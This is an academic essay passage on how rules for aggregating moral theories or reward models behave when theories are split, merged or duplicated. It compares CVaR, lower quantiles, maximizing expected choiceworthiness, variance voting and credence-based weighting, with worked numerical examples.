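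The first bound follows from the form of CVaR that reassigns weights, in which the versions' combined weight can be at most w/α, and never more than 1. Each of their scores moves by at most ε, so every permitted average moves by at most min(1, w/α) × ε, and so does the lowest one. A lemma in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) gives nearly the same bound. It bounds the change in CVaR by the Wasserstein distance divided by the share of the weight in the tail. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that the weight has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, and here it is at most wε. The quantile is the point where the cumulative weight reaches α, so it cannot move by more than ε if no score does.

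In the running example, A leads B by 0.5 under Q_0.25. If one view is replaced with near-duplicates that differ from it by at most ε, each action's quantile can move by at most ε, so the lead cannot reverse unless ε is at least 0.25. Under CVaR_0.25, B leads by 1.5 and each action's value can move by at most 0.8ε, so ε would have to be at least about 0.94. Small differences between versions therefore matter little as long as the designer conserves weight. If every model gets equal weight instead, each near-duplicate also adds weight, and its effect is close to that of an exact copy.

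The bounds require every version of a view to stay close, not just the versions that hold most of its weight. If a twentieth of the deontological model's weight (0.01 of the total) goes to an absolutist version that scores A at −100, and the rest still scores it at 2, CVaR_0.25 falls from 2.6 to −1.48, while Q_0.25 remains 5. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses the same construction, a tiny share of the weight on a very bad outcome, to prove that one of its robustness bounds cannot be improved.

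Random error in the models is different because it usually has no fixed limit. Suppose many reward models estimate the same score with independent, normally distributed errors. The minimum of two such models is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the true score, the minimum of ten is 1.54 below, and the minimum of a hundred is 2.51 below. The minimum keeps falling as the designer adds models, while the lower quartile settles at about 0.67 standard deviations below the true score and CVaR_0.25 at about 1.27. If the models are equally noisy about every action, all actions drop by the same amount on average, so none gains an advantage. But if the models are noisier about some actions, the minimum penalizes those actions more with every model added.

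Developers take the minimum over models that estimate a single reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats each member of its ensemble as an independent estimate of the true reward and uses the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* argues that a system cannot exploit an overestimate as long as at least one member does not share it, but concedes that this caution can reduce performance. This argument supports adding more estimates of one view, but it doesn't justify letting the noisiest estimate of utilitarianism determine what utilitarianism contributes to a comparison with deontology.

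### Other ways to merge

A designer who wants one duty-based model can use the worst score in the family instead of the average, on the grounds that an action should satisfy every theory of duty. The duty-based model then gives A a 2 with a weight of 0.4, so the low deontological score now counts for contractualism as well. A's CVaR_0.25 and Q_0.25 both become 2, so B wins under either rule, and A's mean drops from 5.8 to 4.8, just above B's 4.7. Unlike averaging, which can never lower CVaR, merging by the worst score can never raise it.

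Another option is to train a single reward model on comparisons that follow both principles, without labeling which principle each comparison follows. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, standard preference learning then ranks actions by Borda count rather than by average score. An action's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another action. Each principle contributes an action's rank among the alternatives but not the size of its advantage. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average score from such comparisons, however many it receives.

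Suppose half the comparisons follow deontology, which scores A at 2 and B at 5, and half follow contractualism, which scores A at 7 and B at 5. If A and B are the only actions, each wins half the time and the pooled model scores them equally, whereas averaging the two principles' scores puts B ahead by 5 to 4.5. If the training data also include a third action that deontology scores at 1 and contractualism at 6, A beats it under both principles and B under only one, so A moves ahead. If the third action instead scores 3 and 4, B beats it under both principles and A under only one, so B moves ahead. Pooling thus makes the comparison between A and B depend on which other actions are in the data. It also weights each principle by its share of the comparisons, which may be unrelated to anyone's credence in that principle.

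Siththaranjan and colleagues compared models trained only on harmlessness, only on helpfulness, and on both pooled together. On prompts designed to break safeguards, the harmlessness model preferred the harmful response 3.7 percent of the time and the helpfulness model 52.4 percent, with the pooled model in between at 25.1 percent. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers note that one could keep separate models and combine them explicitly, provided someone recorded which principle each comparison followed.

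Where nobody did, their method for learning a distribution of scores can still give a warning. They measured how much of the variation in scores depended on the response itself rather than on unrecorded factors, such as the principle a rater had in mind. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the pooled data. A low share for a model that supposedly represents one ethical view would suggest that it represents more than one.

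### Combining in two stages

Using CVaR inside each family and then again across families, instead of choosing between averaging and taking the worst score, gives a different result from using CVaR once. At α = 0.75, with all five models separate, A scores 4.87 and B 4.6, so A wins. If the designer first applies CVaR_0.75 to deontology and contractualism, the duty-based family's score for A is (0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 7) / 0.75, or 3.67. Applying CVaR_0.75 again to the four remaining scores gives A 4.49. B stays at 4.6 and wins. Taking the quantile Q_0.25 in two stages also makes B the winner, because it reduces A's score from 5 to 2.

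The score falls here because each stage can multiply a model's weight by up to 1/α, so two stages can multiply it by up to 1/α². Two stages can also raise the score. Suppose one view has half the weight and scores an action at 4. A family of versions has the other half, with a quarter of the family's weight on a version that scores the action at 0 and the rest on versions that score it at 10. At α = 0.5, taking CVaR once gives 3, because the worst half includes the version at 0. Taking it in two stages gives the family a 5 first. The worst half then consists only of the view that scores the action at 4, so the result is 4 and the version at 0 doesn't affect it.

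Few rules avoid this. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) studies the same problem for risks that unfold over time, where the stages are dates. It considers measures that respond to every possible loss, rise when losses rise, and increase by the same amount when a fixed amount is added to every loss. If such a measure depends only on the final distribution and always gives the same answer in two stages as in one, it must be entropic. For rewards, the cautious entropic rules are the weighted soft minimum and its two limits, the mean and the minimum. If doubling every score must also double the result, only the mean and the minimum remain.

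The soft minimum passes the test because it averages e^(−c·s) and then converts the result back into a score, and a properly weighted average of group averages equals the overall average. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adopts an entropic measure for this reason and contrasts it with CVaR, which fails the test. At c = 0.25, A scores 5.11 whether or not the designer first combines deontology and contractualism with the same formula. Merging them by ordinary averaging does change the score, raising it to 5.50.

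The soft minimum is also very sensitive to extreme scores. If the deontological score for A drops to −100, the soft minimum falls to about −94, even lower than the CVaR_0.25 of −79. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR as an alternative when very low scores are common enough to make the entropic estimate unstable.

Beiglböck and colleagues argue that a risk measure can often reasonably depend on when information arrives, and that a measure allowed to do this can use CVaR at each stage. They do not conclude that everyone should use an entropic rule. By analogy, a designer could accept that the result depends on how the theories are grouped. The grouping would then affect the choice as openly as the credences do, and someone would have to justify it.

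The order of the stages matters for another reason when actions have uncertain outcomes. Dietrich imagines a person who divides their credence equally between two risk-averse theories. One option has a certain outcome, which one theory values at 4 and the other at 0. The second option is a coin toss between an outcome that both theories value at 4 and one that both value at 0. Because they are risk-averse, both theories value the toss at 1. Averaging the theories' values for the options gives 2 for the certain option and 1 for the toss. Averaging their values for the final outcomes gives 2 for both options, and applying the theories' risk aversion to the moral uncertainty as well gives 1 for both. These methods are certain to agree only if the person is sure that the correct theory values a risky option at the average value of its outcomes.

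One could try to avoid these problems by forbidding groups and always applying CVaR to the most finely divided theories. Decision theorists have debated the same move for risk-weighted expected utility, the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory that lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show that this theory, unlike ordinary expected utility, depends on how one groups outcomes. In their example, a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is worth 5/9. Replacing the two lower outcomes with a single outcome at their combined risk-weighted value, 1/4, reduces the gamble's value to 4/9. Buchak holds that the theory applies only to outcomes that specify everything the person cares about.

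Thoma and Weisberg object that no option is free of risk at that level of detail. Most people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble that offers a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, and the theory was meant to make sense of this preference. But a life that includes a sure million can still go well or badly. Once Thoma and Weisberg add a modest amount of such uncertainty to every outcome, the theory ranks the gamble higher (0.900 versus 0.887). Buchak (2017) answered the criticism in *Replies to Commentators*.

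Action B looks safe because all five models score it between 4 and 5. Suppose each view has two equally weighted versions, one scoring every action 3 points higher than the original view and the other 3 points lower. Both actions' means stay the same, but B's CVaR_0.25 falls from 4.1 to 1.4 and A's from 2.6 to 1.0, so B's lead shrinks from 1.5 to 0.4.

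## The case for expected choiceworthiness: an average does not depend on the count

Splitting each view into a high-scoring and a low-scoring version changes CVaR but not the mean. The mean's stability is one of the best reasons to combine theories by maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Some rules are far less stable than CVaR. Philosophers raised the theory-individuation problem against a rule that can change its answer when someone splits a theory into parts that agree about the choice and divide the theory's credence between them.

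### Sophie and her two utilitarianisms

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following the moral theory one has most credence in. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, notes that many people already behave this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to do what their theory prescribes. The rule is also attractive in practice because people can apply it without comparing one theory's numbers with another's.

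MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe two repairable faults in the rule of following one's favourite theory. The first arises when theories tie. Someone split equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish themselves for it on Thursday, because a favourite theory permits each act. The second arises when the favourite theory permits two options and a less credible theory forbids one of them. The rule then treats the two as equally good, although only one carries any moral risk. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman repaired both faults by adding clauses, which made the rule less simple.

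MacAskill and Ord think a third fault is much deeper. Sophie can kill one person to save ten (option A) or refrain (option B). She has 40 percent credence in a non-consequentialist theory that forbids the killing and 60 percent in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires it. She then learns of a subtle distinction and realizes that her utilitarianism covered two slightly different theories.

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Option permitted |
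|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consequentialism | 40% | 40% | B |
| Utilitarianism | 60% | | A |
| Utilitarianism, first version | | 30% | A |
| Utilitarianism, second version | | 30% | A |
| Choice under My Favourite Theory | A | B | |

Sophie is as confident as before that she should kill the one, and both versions of utilitarianism still agree about it. The choice reverses because the rule depends only on the largest single credence. A would still have won if the split had been 45 and 15 percent, so the result depends on how evenly the distinction happens to divide her credence. Gustafsson and Torpman answered with a principle for deciding when two theories are versions of the same theory.

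This failure is more basic than those of the quantile and CVaR, which don't change under any exact split that conserves weight. Merging is also a problem for My Favourite Theory. The five reward models in the running example each have a weight of 0.2, so there is no favourite. If the designer merges deontology and contractualism, the merged duty-based model has a weight of 0.4 and becomes the favourite. B then wins because that model scores B at 5 and A at 4.5.

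### Adding up the credence behind each option

An obvious repair is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, whichever theories permit it. MacAskill and Ord call this rule My Favourite Option. Sophie adds up her credences in the theories that permit A. The total is 60 percent both before and after her discovery, so she chooses A both times.

MacAskill and Ord conclude that the rule isn't sensitive to individuation. This is true for Sophie, whose two utilitarian theories agree about the case, but not for mergers of theories that disagree. Among the five reward models, those that score A at least as high as B have a total weight of 0.8, and those that score B at least as high as A have a total weight of 0.4. The care model scores the two equally, so it counts toward both totals. After the duty-based merger, both totals are 0.6, so the rule goes from clearly choosing A to a tie.

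Their own reasons for rejecting My Favourite Option concern what it ignores. It can lead a person in a circle, and each time round leave them worse off. In their example, Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories, which rank four options differently:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best option first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| Second | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
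| Third | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

If Ursula starts with A and someone offers her B, two of the three theories favour the exchange, so she accepts. Two theories also favour exchanging B for C, and two favour exchanging C for A′. But all three theories rank A′ below A.

My Favourite Option also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose that under a theory with 51 percent credence, A is permissible and B is slightly wrong, while under a theory with 49 percent, A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. The rule selects A, which seems reckless.

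In a more elaborate case, a doctor, Susan, has one vial of a drug for two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. Giving Anne all of it would leave her with a welfare of 50, giving Charlotte all of it would leave her with 100, and splitting it would leave each with 49. A patient who gets none has a welfare of 0. Susan has equal credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. If it counts, giving everything to Anne is a grave mistake, and if it doesn't, giving everything to Charlotte is. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong either way, yet it looks like the sensible choice. It can never be chosen under My Favourite Option, because it isn't permissible under either theory. Under MEC, splitting has an average of 73.5 and each of the other options has 50.

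Susan's case is also awkward for the cautious rules. If her reward models output total welfare, giving everything to Anne scores 50 on both theories, and splitting scores 49 on one of them. The minimum therefore favours giving everything to Anne, as do the lower quantile and CVaR at any level up to 0.5. These rules favour splitting only if each theory's scores measure the shortfall from that theory's best option, which makes Susan's worst result −2 instead of −50. MEC, which needs no common zero, selects the split under either convention.

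### Why splitting and merging leave the average alone

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, writes the expected choiceworthiness of an option A as

EC(A) = Σ P(T_j) × c_j(A),

where P(T_j) is the credence in theory T_j and c_j(A) is the number that this theory gives to A. Suppose someone replaces a theory that has credence p and score s with versions that have credences p_i and scores s_i. The total stays the same whenever Σ p_i s_i = p s. This holds for exact copies that share the old credence, for differing versions whose credence-weighted average is the original score, and for any merger that uses such an average.

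| Change, with conserved weight | My Favourite Theory | My Favourite Option | Quantile | CVaR | MEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact split | can change | same | same | same | same |
| Versions that average to the old score | can change | can change | can change | same or lower | same |
| Merger by weighted average | can change | can change | can change | same or higher | same |

CVaR passes only the first of these tests, and no adjustment to the tail would let it pass the other two. Suppose a rule returns the model's own score when there is only one model, and gives the same result however the designer merges models by weighted average. Merging all five models into one gives scores of 5.8 for A and 4.7 for B, so the rule must also give those results before the merge. Any rule that meets both conditions is therefore the mean. A designer who wants extra caution about low scores has to accept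 that the result will depend somewhat on how theories are grouped.

MEC's invariance has two conditions. The new versions must average to the old score, or the total changes. If half of utilitarianism's weight goes to a version that scores A at 0 and the other half stays at 9, A's mean falls from 5.8 to 4.9. This seems right, because the designer has learned something about what utilitarianism implies and has not merely relabelled it. The new versions must also have the same total credence as the original theory. If each model gets equal weight instead, extra copies can change which option has the highest mean.

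Conserved credence is easier to defend for MEC than for a collection of models with equal weights. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) assumes that credences obey the laws of probability and that the theories form a partition, meaning that they don't overlap and together cover every possibility the person takes seriously. Splitting utilitarianism into two versions therefore cannot by itself raise its total credence. The person might become more confident in utilitarianism after thinking about its versions, but would need a reason other than the number of versions.

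MacAskill and Ord support MEC by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts. They imagine someone who is deciding whether to eat chicken. This person is certain that eating a person would be wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. The doubt might be factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which experiences make something a person, and the decider might not know which. MacAskill and Ord find it bizarre that the decision could depend on which kind of doubt it is, as it might if the two kinds called for different rules. Since expected utility is the standard rule for uncertainty about facts, they take MEC to be the default for uncertainty about morality.

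The comparison with empirical uncertainty suits the individuation problem well. A forecaster who splits "rain" into "morning rain" and "afternoon rain" does not change the expected value of carrying an umbrella, provided the probabilities and values are coherent. But the comparison is a weaker argument against CVaR than it looks, because MacAskill and Ord say they are open to Buchak's risk-weighted theory as long as it applies to both empirical and moral uncertainty. A designer who used CVaR for both would meet that condition, but one who averaged over uncertain consequences and then took CVaR across theories would need a reason for the difference.

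### When theories share no scale

MEC still needs a common unit, and MacAskill and colleagues think theories sometimes share one. For example, suppose two forms of utilitarianism differ only over whether animals count. Both assign the same value to saving a human life, so that value can serve as the unit. Versions of one moral view will often be comparable in this way.

Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, are harder to compare. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. Extending a 16-year-old's life by nine years is then worth √25 − √16, or 1 prioritarian unit, and 9 utilitarian units. Extending a 64-year-old's life by nine years is also worth 9 utilitarian units, but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54 prioritarian units. One prioritarian unit corresponds to 9 utilitarian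 units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second, so agreeing that lives are worth saving doesn't give the two theories a common unit.

For theories without a common unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting, which subtracts the mean from each theory's scores for the available options, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies MEC. This is meant to give equally credible theories an "equal say". A theory that scores all options alike has no influence on the choice. If each theory's scores are plotted as a point in space, a theory's distance from the nearest theory of that kind is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so theories with equal standard deviations are at equal distances.

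The philosopher Ted Lockhart earlier proposed equalizing the gap between each theory's best and worst options instead. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that sort almost everything into two categories. In one of their cases, a person has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. Equalizing the ranges over all possible options makes lying to a murderer at the door as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one, so the person should not lie even to save their family.

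Under variance voting, the result again depends on how theories are grouped. Suppose there are two options, X and Y. One moral view has credence 0.6, split between a version with credence 0.35 that favours X and a version with credence 0.25 that favours Y by the same amount on the view's own scale. A rival theory with credence 0.4 also favours Y. With only two options, normalizing gives every theory the same gap between X and Y, so the result is a vote weighted by credence.

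| Order of steps | Weight for X | Weight for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize all three separately | 0.35 | 0.65 | Y |
| Merge the two versions, then normalize | 0.60 | 0.40 | X |

When the designer merges first, the two versions mostly cancel out, so the merged view favours X only slightly. Normalizing then scales this slight advantage up to full size and gives it the whole 0.6. Unlike in plain MEC, averaging before normalizing gives a different result from averaging afterwards.

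### Merging first can punish the wrong theory

MacAskill and colleagues rejected a procedure of this kind, which would first average the theories that are comparable with one another, then combine the results with incomparable theories, and finally add theories that only rank options. They objected that it violates a condition they call Updating Consistency. This condition requires that if A beats B and a theory ranks A above B, raising one's credence in that theory does not make B win. In their counterexample, the option that one theory ranks highest loses when credence in that theory is 2/9, but wins when that credence is reduced to zero.

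The example with X and Y has the same defect, because evidence against a theory that favours Y can make Y win. Suppose the designer merges first, so X wins, and then loses all credence in the version that favoured Y, which had credence 0.25. The remaining credences rescale to 0.47 for the version that favours X and 0.53 for the rival, so Y now wins.

MEC with a common scale always satisfies Updating Consistency. A's lead over B is the credence-weighted average of its leads on the separate theories, and raising the credence in one theory pulls this average towards that theory's own lead. The lower quantile and CVaR can both violate the condition, even when nobody merges anything. Take three theories and let α = 0.3:

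| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.36 | 8 | 7 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2 | 9 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.24 | 9 | 1 |

At first, A gets 2 and B gets 1 under both rules, so A wins. Then the credence in the first theory rises to 0.36 and the others shrink in proportion. A still gets 2, because the second theory still fills the worst 0.3 of the weight. The third theory no longer fills it for B, so B's quantile rises to 7 and its CVaR to 2.2. B now wins under both rules, although the only theory that gained credence ranks A higher.

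For the same reason, a group that adds copies of the first theory's reward model to promote A can make B win instead. With ten equally weighted models, two for the first theory, five for the second and three for the third, one extra copy of the first theory's model makes B win under the quantile, and three extra copies make B win under CVaR.

### Normalizing on a common scale

MacAskill and colleagues normalize each comparable set of theories together instead of merging them first. They pool the scores that the set's members give to all the options, on their common scale, and rescale the whole set so that the variance of the pooled scores equals the variance of each incomparable theory. In the example, the two versions of the divided view have equal gaps, so pooling changes nothing and Y wins by 0.65 to 0.35. If one version had much larger gaps than the other, pooling would preserve that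 difference, while normalizing each version separately would erase it.

The proposal does not specify whether members with more credence count for more in the pooled variance, which matters for individuation. Suppose one version scores X at 3 and Y at −3, and another scores X at −1 and Y at 1. Without weights, the pooled variance is 5. If someone splits the first version into two identical parts, the variance rises to 6.33 and the whole set's scores shrink, so an exact split changes the result. Weighting the pool by credence prevents this.

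Even with those weights, splitting a view into versions that differ can change the result. Suppose a view with credence 0.6 scores X at 1 and Y at −1, and a rival with credence 0.4 scores them the other way round. X wins. If the two versions just described replace the view, each with half its credence, their scores still average to 1 and −1, so plain MEC would give the same result as before. But the pooled standard deviation is now 2.24, so each version's scores are divided by 2.24, and the view's contribution falls from 0.6 to 0.27. Y wins. With this remedy, variance voting can pass the exact-split test, but like CVaR it fails when versions disagree.

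The philosopher Christian Tarsney pointed out a further difficulty to MacAskill and colleagues. When a theory's scores depend on an unknown fact, averaging over the fact before normalizing amounts to another merger, and it violates Updating Consistency in the same way. They tentatively reply that one should average over facts and theories in a single step. But this overrides any moral theory that rejects averaging over facts, such as one that judges a risky option by its worst outcome.

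### A measure for options, but not for theories

Variance voting also depends on how one counts options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two theories and four options:

| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. If someone divides D into two options with no morally relevant difference between them, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence relative to the first.

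Their solution is to give each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1, which mathematicians call a measure. If each of the four options has a size of 1/4, the two halves of D can have 1/8 each, and both variances stay at 54. This applies conserved weight to options instead of theories.

Gustafsson doubts that using a measure fully works. It helps when one option splits into two more specific ones, but not when a duplicate is added alongside the original. The original then keeps its full size and the duplicate adds its own, so the variance can change even though the person has gained no morally different choice. Similarly, when another team supplies a second deontological model, designers of reward models must decide whether to treat it as part of a view they already have or as an addition.

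MacAskill and colleagues argue in a footnote that their own trouble with counting options doesn't weaken their objection to My Favourite Theory, because a measure solves the problem for options, while they cannot see how to use one to solve theory-individuation. But credence is already a measure over theories, and the total stays the same when Sophie's 60 percent is split into 30 and 30. My Favourite Theory fails because it then selects the single theory with the most credence. How much a measure helps with theories therefore depends on the rule that uses it. With the quantile and CVaR, it makes exact splits harmless, and with MEC on a common scale, it also handles splits into differing versions and mergers by average.

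### Standardized reward models

Developers who standardize reward models face the same question of which step comes first, even if they aren't thinking about moral theories. Montero and colleagues, for example, standardize each reward signal before combining them. This prevents a signal with large numbers from dominating, but it also removes the invariance that makes the plain mean attractive.

Suppose there are only two actions to score, A and B. If the designer standardizes the five models separately, the utilitarian, virtue and contractualist models favour A by the same gap, with a total weight of 0.6. The deontological model favours B by that gap with a weight of 0.2, and the care model is indifferent, so A wins easily. If the designer averages the deontological and contractualist models before standardizing, the merged model favours B with a weight of 0.4. The models favouring A also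 have a total weight of 0.4, so the actions tie. Without standardization, the means are 5.8 for A and 4.7 for B, with or without the merger.

The order matters more when the merged models agree less. Suppose two standardized models have equal weight and a correlation of ρ across a batch of responses. Their average has a standard deviation of √((1 + ρ)/2), so standardizing it again multiplies its scores by √(2/(1 + ρ)). This factor is 1.03 for near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.9, 1.41 for uncorrelated models, and 2 for models with a correlation of −0.5. The order therefore has little effect for near-duplicates, but averaging two conflicting principles before standardizing exaggerates whatever they still agree on.

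### The price of a common scale

A common scale preserves MEC's independence from the count, but it also lets theories with high stakes dominate. Makins describes a lottery winner who has 40 percent credence in a theory on which giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to family is worth 10. The other 60 percent goes to a theory on which they are worth 40 and 60, respectively. MEC favours the charity by 424 to 40, and the charity would still win if the credence in the first theory fell to 2 percent. Makins calls this swamping and notes that it results from MEC's sensitivity to stakes, which is also one of its attractions.

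MacAskill and colleagues report a more extreme case in population ethics, from the philosopher Brian Hedden. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If one unit of total wellbeing counts the same as one unit of average wellbeing, MEC favours the policy unless the person is more than 99.99999999 percent confident that only average wellbeing matters.

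Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this danger is hard to exclude because any theory has amplified versions. These multiply the stakes by some constant but, considered alone, give the same verdicts for the same reasons, so we cannot distinguish them by the usual ways of testing moral theories. MEC's ranking doesn't depend on how many versions of deontology there are, but it can change if one of them is greatly amplified. In the running example, A leads B by 1.1 under the mean. If a twentieth of deontology's weight, or 0.01 of the total, goes to a version with 38 times the stakes, B wins by 6.55 to 6.54.

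This is not a good reason to prefer CVaR, at least when the danger comes from very low scores, because CVaR magnifies their effect by 1/α as long as the theory's weight stays in the tail. The absolutist version of deontology from the previous section, which has a weight of 0.01 and scores A at −100, lowers A's mean by 1.02 and its CVaR_0.25 by 4.08. CVaR does limit the influence of a theory that gives an action an extremely high score. Of the three rules, only the quantile limits the influence of both extremely low and extremely high scores, as long as the theory's weight is too small to move the quantile far.

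Variance voting removes swamping, but Baker finds it unacceptable that the rule ignores stakes entirely. Suppose someone is equally confident in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. Variance voting gives the two equal influence, even though lives are at stake under Singer's view and only bowling is at stake under Dudeism.

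Gustafsson shows that ignoring stakes can also produce plans that are worse than an alternative on every theory. Suppose a person has equal credence in two theories and will soon read an argument that raises their credence in one of them to 0.6, though nobody yet knows which. The person will then choose between an option worth 4 on both theories and an option worth 5 on the theory that gained credence and 1 on the other. With only two options, variance voting always selects the 5-or-1 option, because it makes the gap between the options equal on both theories, so the theory with more credence determines the choice. If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60 percent chance of favouring it, so the plan's expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same holds if the second theory is true. Always taking the other option would give 4 on either theory, and MEC with a common scale would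 choose it.

The case for MEC is therefore strong only if the designer has a scale they are willing to defend. MacAskill and colleagues argue that many theories share a universal scale of choiceworthiness, independent of any one theory. Makins proposes asking how much a person would want an option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. The answers can share a scale because they come from one person's preferences. Those preferences balance moral commitments against other concerns, so the answers need not grow as large as a theory's own numbers. For an AI system, this would mean asking the designer or the affected public, whose answers would determine how far any theory can dominate.

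Bargaining is a way to proceed without a common scale. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat theories as parties to a negotiation and use a version of the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without agreement. They find that this does much of what they had hoped, but so does a version of MEC with normalized scales, and they leave open which is better. If credences serve as exponents in the product, splitting a theory into identical versions doesn't change the result, because g^0.6 equals g^0.3 × g^0.3. Splitting it into versions with different gains still can, because two unequal gains have a smaller product than two equal gains with the same average.

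## The case for weighting by credence in views, not by number of models

A designer who wants the caution of the lower quantile or CVaR can stop copies from gaining influence without switching to MEC. They can keep either rule and change how the models get their weights. The designer decides how much credence each moral view deserves, then divides that credence among the models that stand for the view. The weight of a model is

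w = C × s,

where C is the credence in its view and s is the model's share of that view. The shares within each view add up to 1. The designer still pools all the models and takes the quantile or CVaR only once, so the views affect nothing but the weights.

In the running example, adding a second copy of the deontological model under credence weighting leaves deontology's total weight at 0.2. A still has the higher Q_0.25, by 5 to 4.5, whereas equal weight per model switched the choice to B. Nobody can control the quantile by supplying more models, and a view's only model keeps its weight however many models are added for other views.

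The result still depends on the number of models unless the designer also assigns credences to the versions within each view. Suppose deontology's weight of 0.2 is split equally between an absolutist model that scores A at −100 and a moderate one that scores it at 2. A's CVaR_0.25 is −38.2. If someone adds two copies of the moderate model and the designer keeps the shares equal, the absolutist model's weight falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and CVaR_0.25 rises to −17.8. The copies can redistribute only deontology's 0.2 of the total weight.

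### Caution as an attitude to risk

Weighting by credence fits the framework used by defenders of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). MacAskill and colleagues accept risk-weighted choiceworthiness if risk-weighting is also right for empirical uncertainty, and the weights in such a rule depend on credences, not on the number of models.

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) explains the risk-weighted rule with a choice between a stable job worth 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up is worth 1 if it fails (probability 0.2), 4 if it does moderately well (0.5), 6 if it does very well (0.29) and 7 if it does amazingly well (0.01). One can compute its expected utility by starting from the worst outcome and adding each improvement times the probability of getting it. The person gets at least 1 for certain, 3 more with probability 0.8, another 2 with probability 0.3 and another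 1 with probability 0.01. The total is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's 4.

Buchak replaces each of these probabilities p with r(p), where r is a function that never decreases and goes from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If the outcomes are x₁ to xₙ from worst to best, and x₀ = 0, the value is

REU = Σ r(probability of at least x_i) × (x_i − x_{i−1}).

With r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, so the start-up is worth only 3.10 and the stable job ranks higher. With r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth 4.88.

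For moral uncertainty, the scores of the theories take the place of the outcomes and credences take the place of the probabilities. CVaR then has the form of Buchak's rule with

r(p) = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

For A at α = 0.25, theories that score it at 5 or more have a total credence of 0.8, and r(0.8) = 0.2. Theories that score it at 6 or more have a total credence of 0.6, and r(0.6) = 0. The value is therefore 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6, as before. For the lower quantile, r(p) is 1 if p is greater than 1 − α and 0 otherwise. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) gives the corresponding functions for financial losses, and *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the one for CVaR. Reversing them to apply to scores instead of losses gives the two functions here, except for ties at the threshold.

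Neither CVaR nor the quantile fully fits Buchak's theory. Easwaran (2026) writes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that Buchak's book requires r to be continuous and to rise everywhere, because means-ends reasoning requires every possible improvement to count for something. CVaR's function is flat at 0 up to p = 1 − α, and the quantile's is flat except at a single jump. If the utilitarian score for A rose from 9 to 900, neither A's Q_0.25 nor its CVaR_0.25 would change. Buchak notes that the minimum has the same defect. Easwaran fixes this for the minimum by giving the worst outcome infinite weight and every other outcome some finite weight, so that the other outcomes can break ties.

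A simpler remedy for CVaR is to blend in some of the mean, as Javed and colleagues do for robots. With 10 percent of the mean and 90 percent of CVaR_0.25, the function r rises everywhere, and B still scores higher than its rival, 4.16 to 2.92. But Baker poses a dilemma for any risk-weighted rule. If r reduces small enough credences to zero, the rule can treat a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as if it were a sure penny. If r doesn't, a theory with high enough stakes will still dominate.

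The blend meets Buchak's requirement, but it also counts the extremely high scores that CVaR ignores. In one of Baker's cases, a person has 99.999 percent credence in a moderate theory, which values the first option at 10 and the second at 5, and the rest in a fanatical theory, which values them at 5 and 1,000,000. MEC favours the second option by about 15 to 10, whereas CVaR_0.25 favours the first by about 10 to 5. The blend also favours the first, but if the fanatical theory values the second option at 10,000,000 instead, the blend favours the second by about 15 to 10.

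### A firefighting robot

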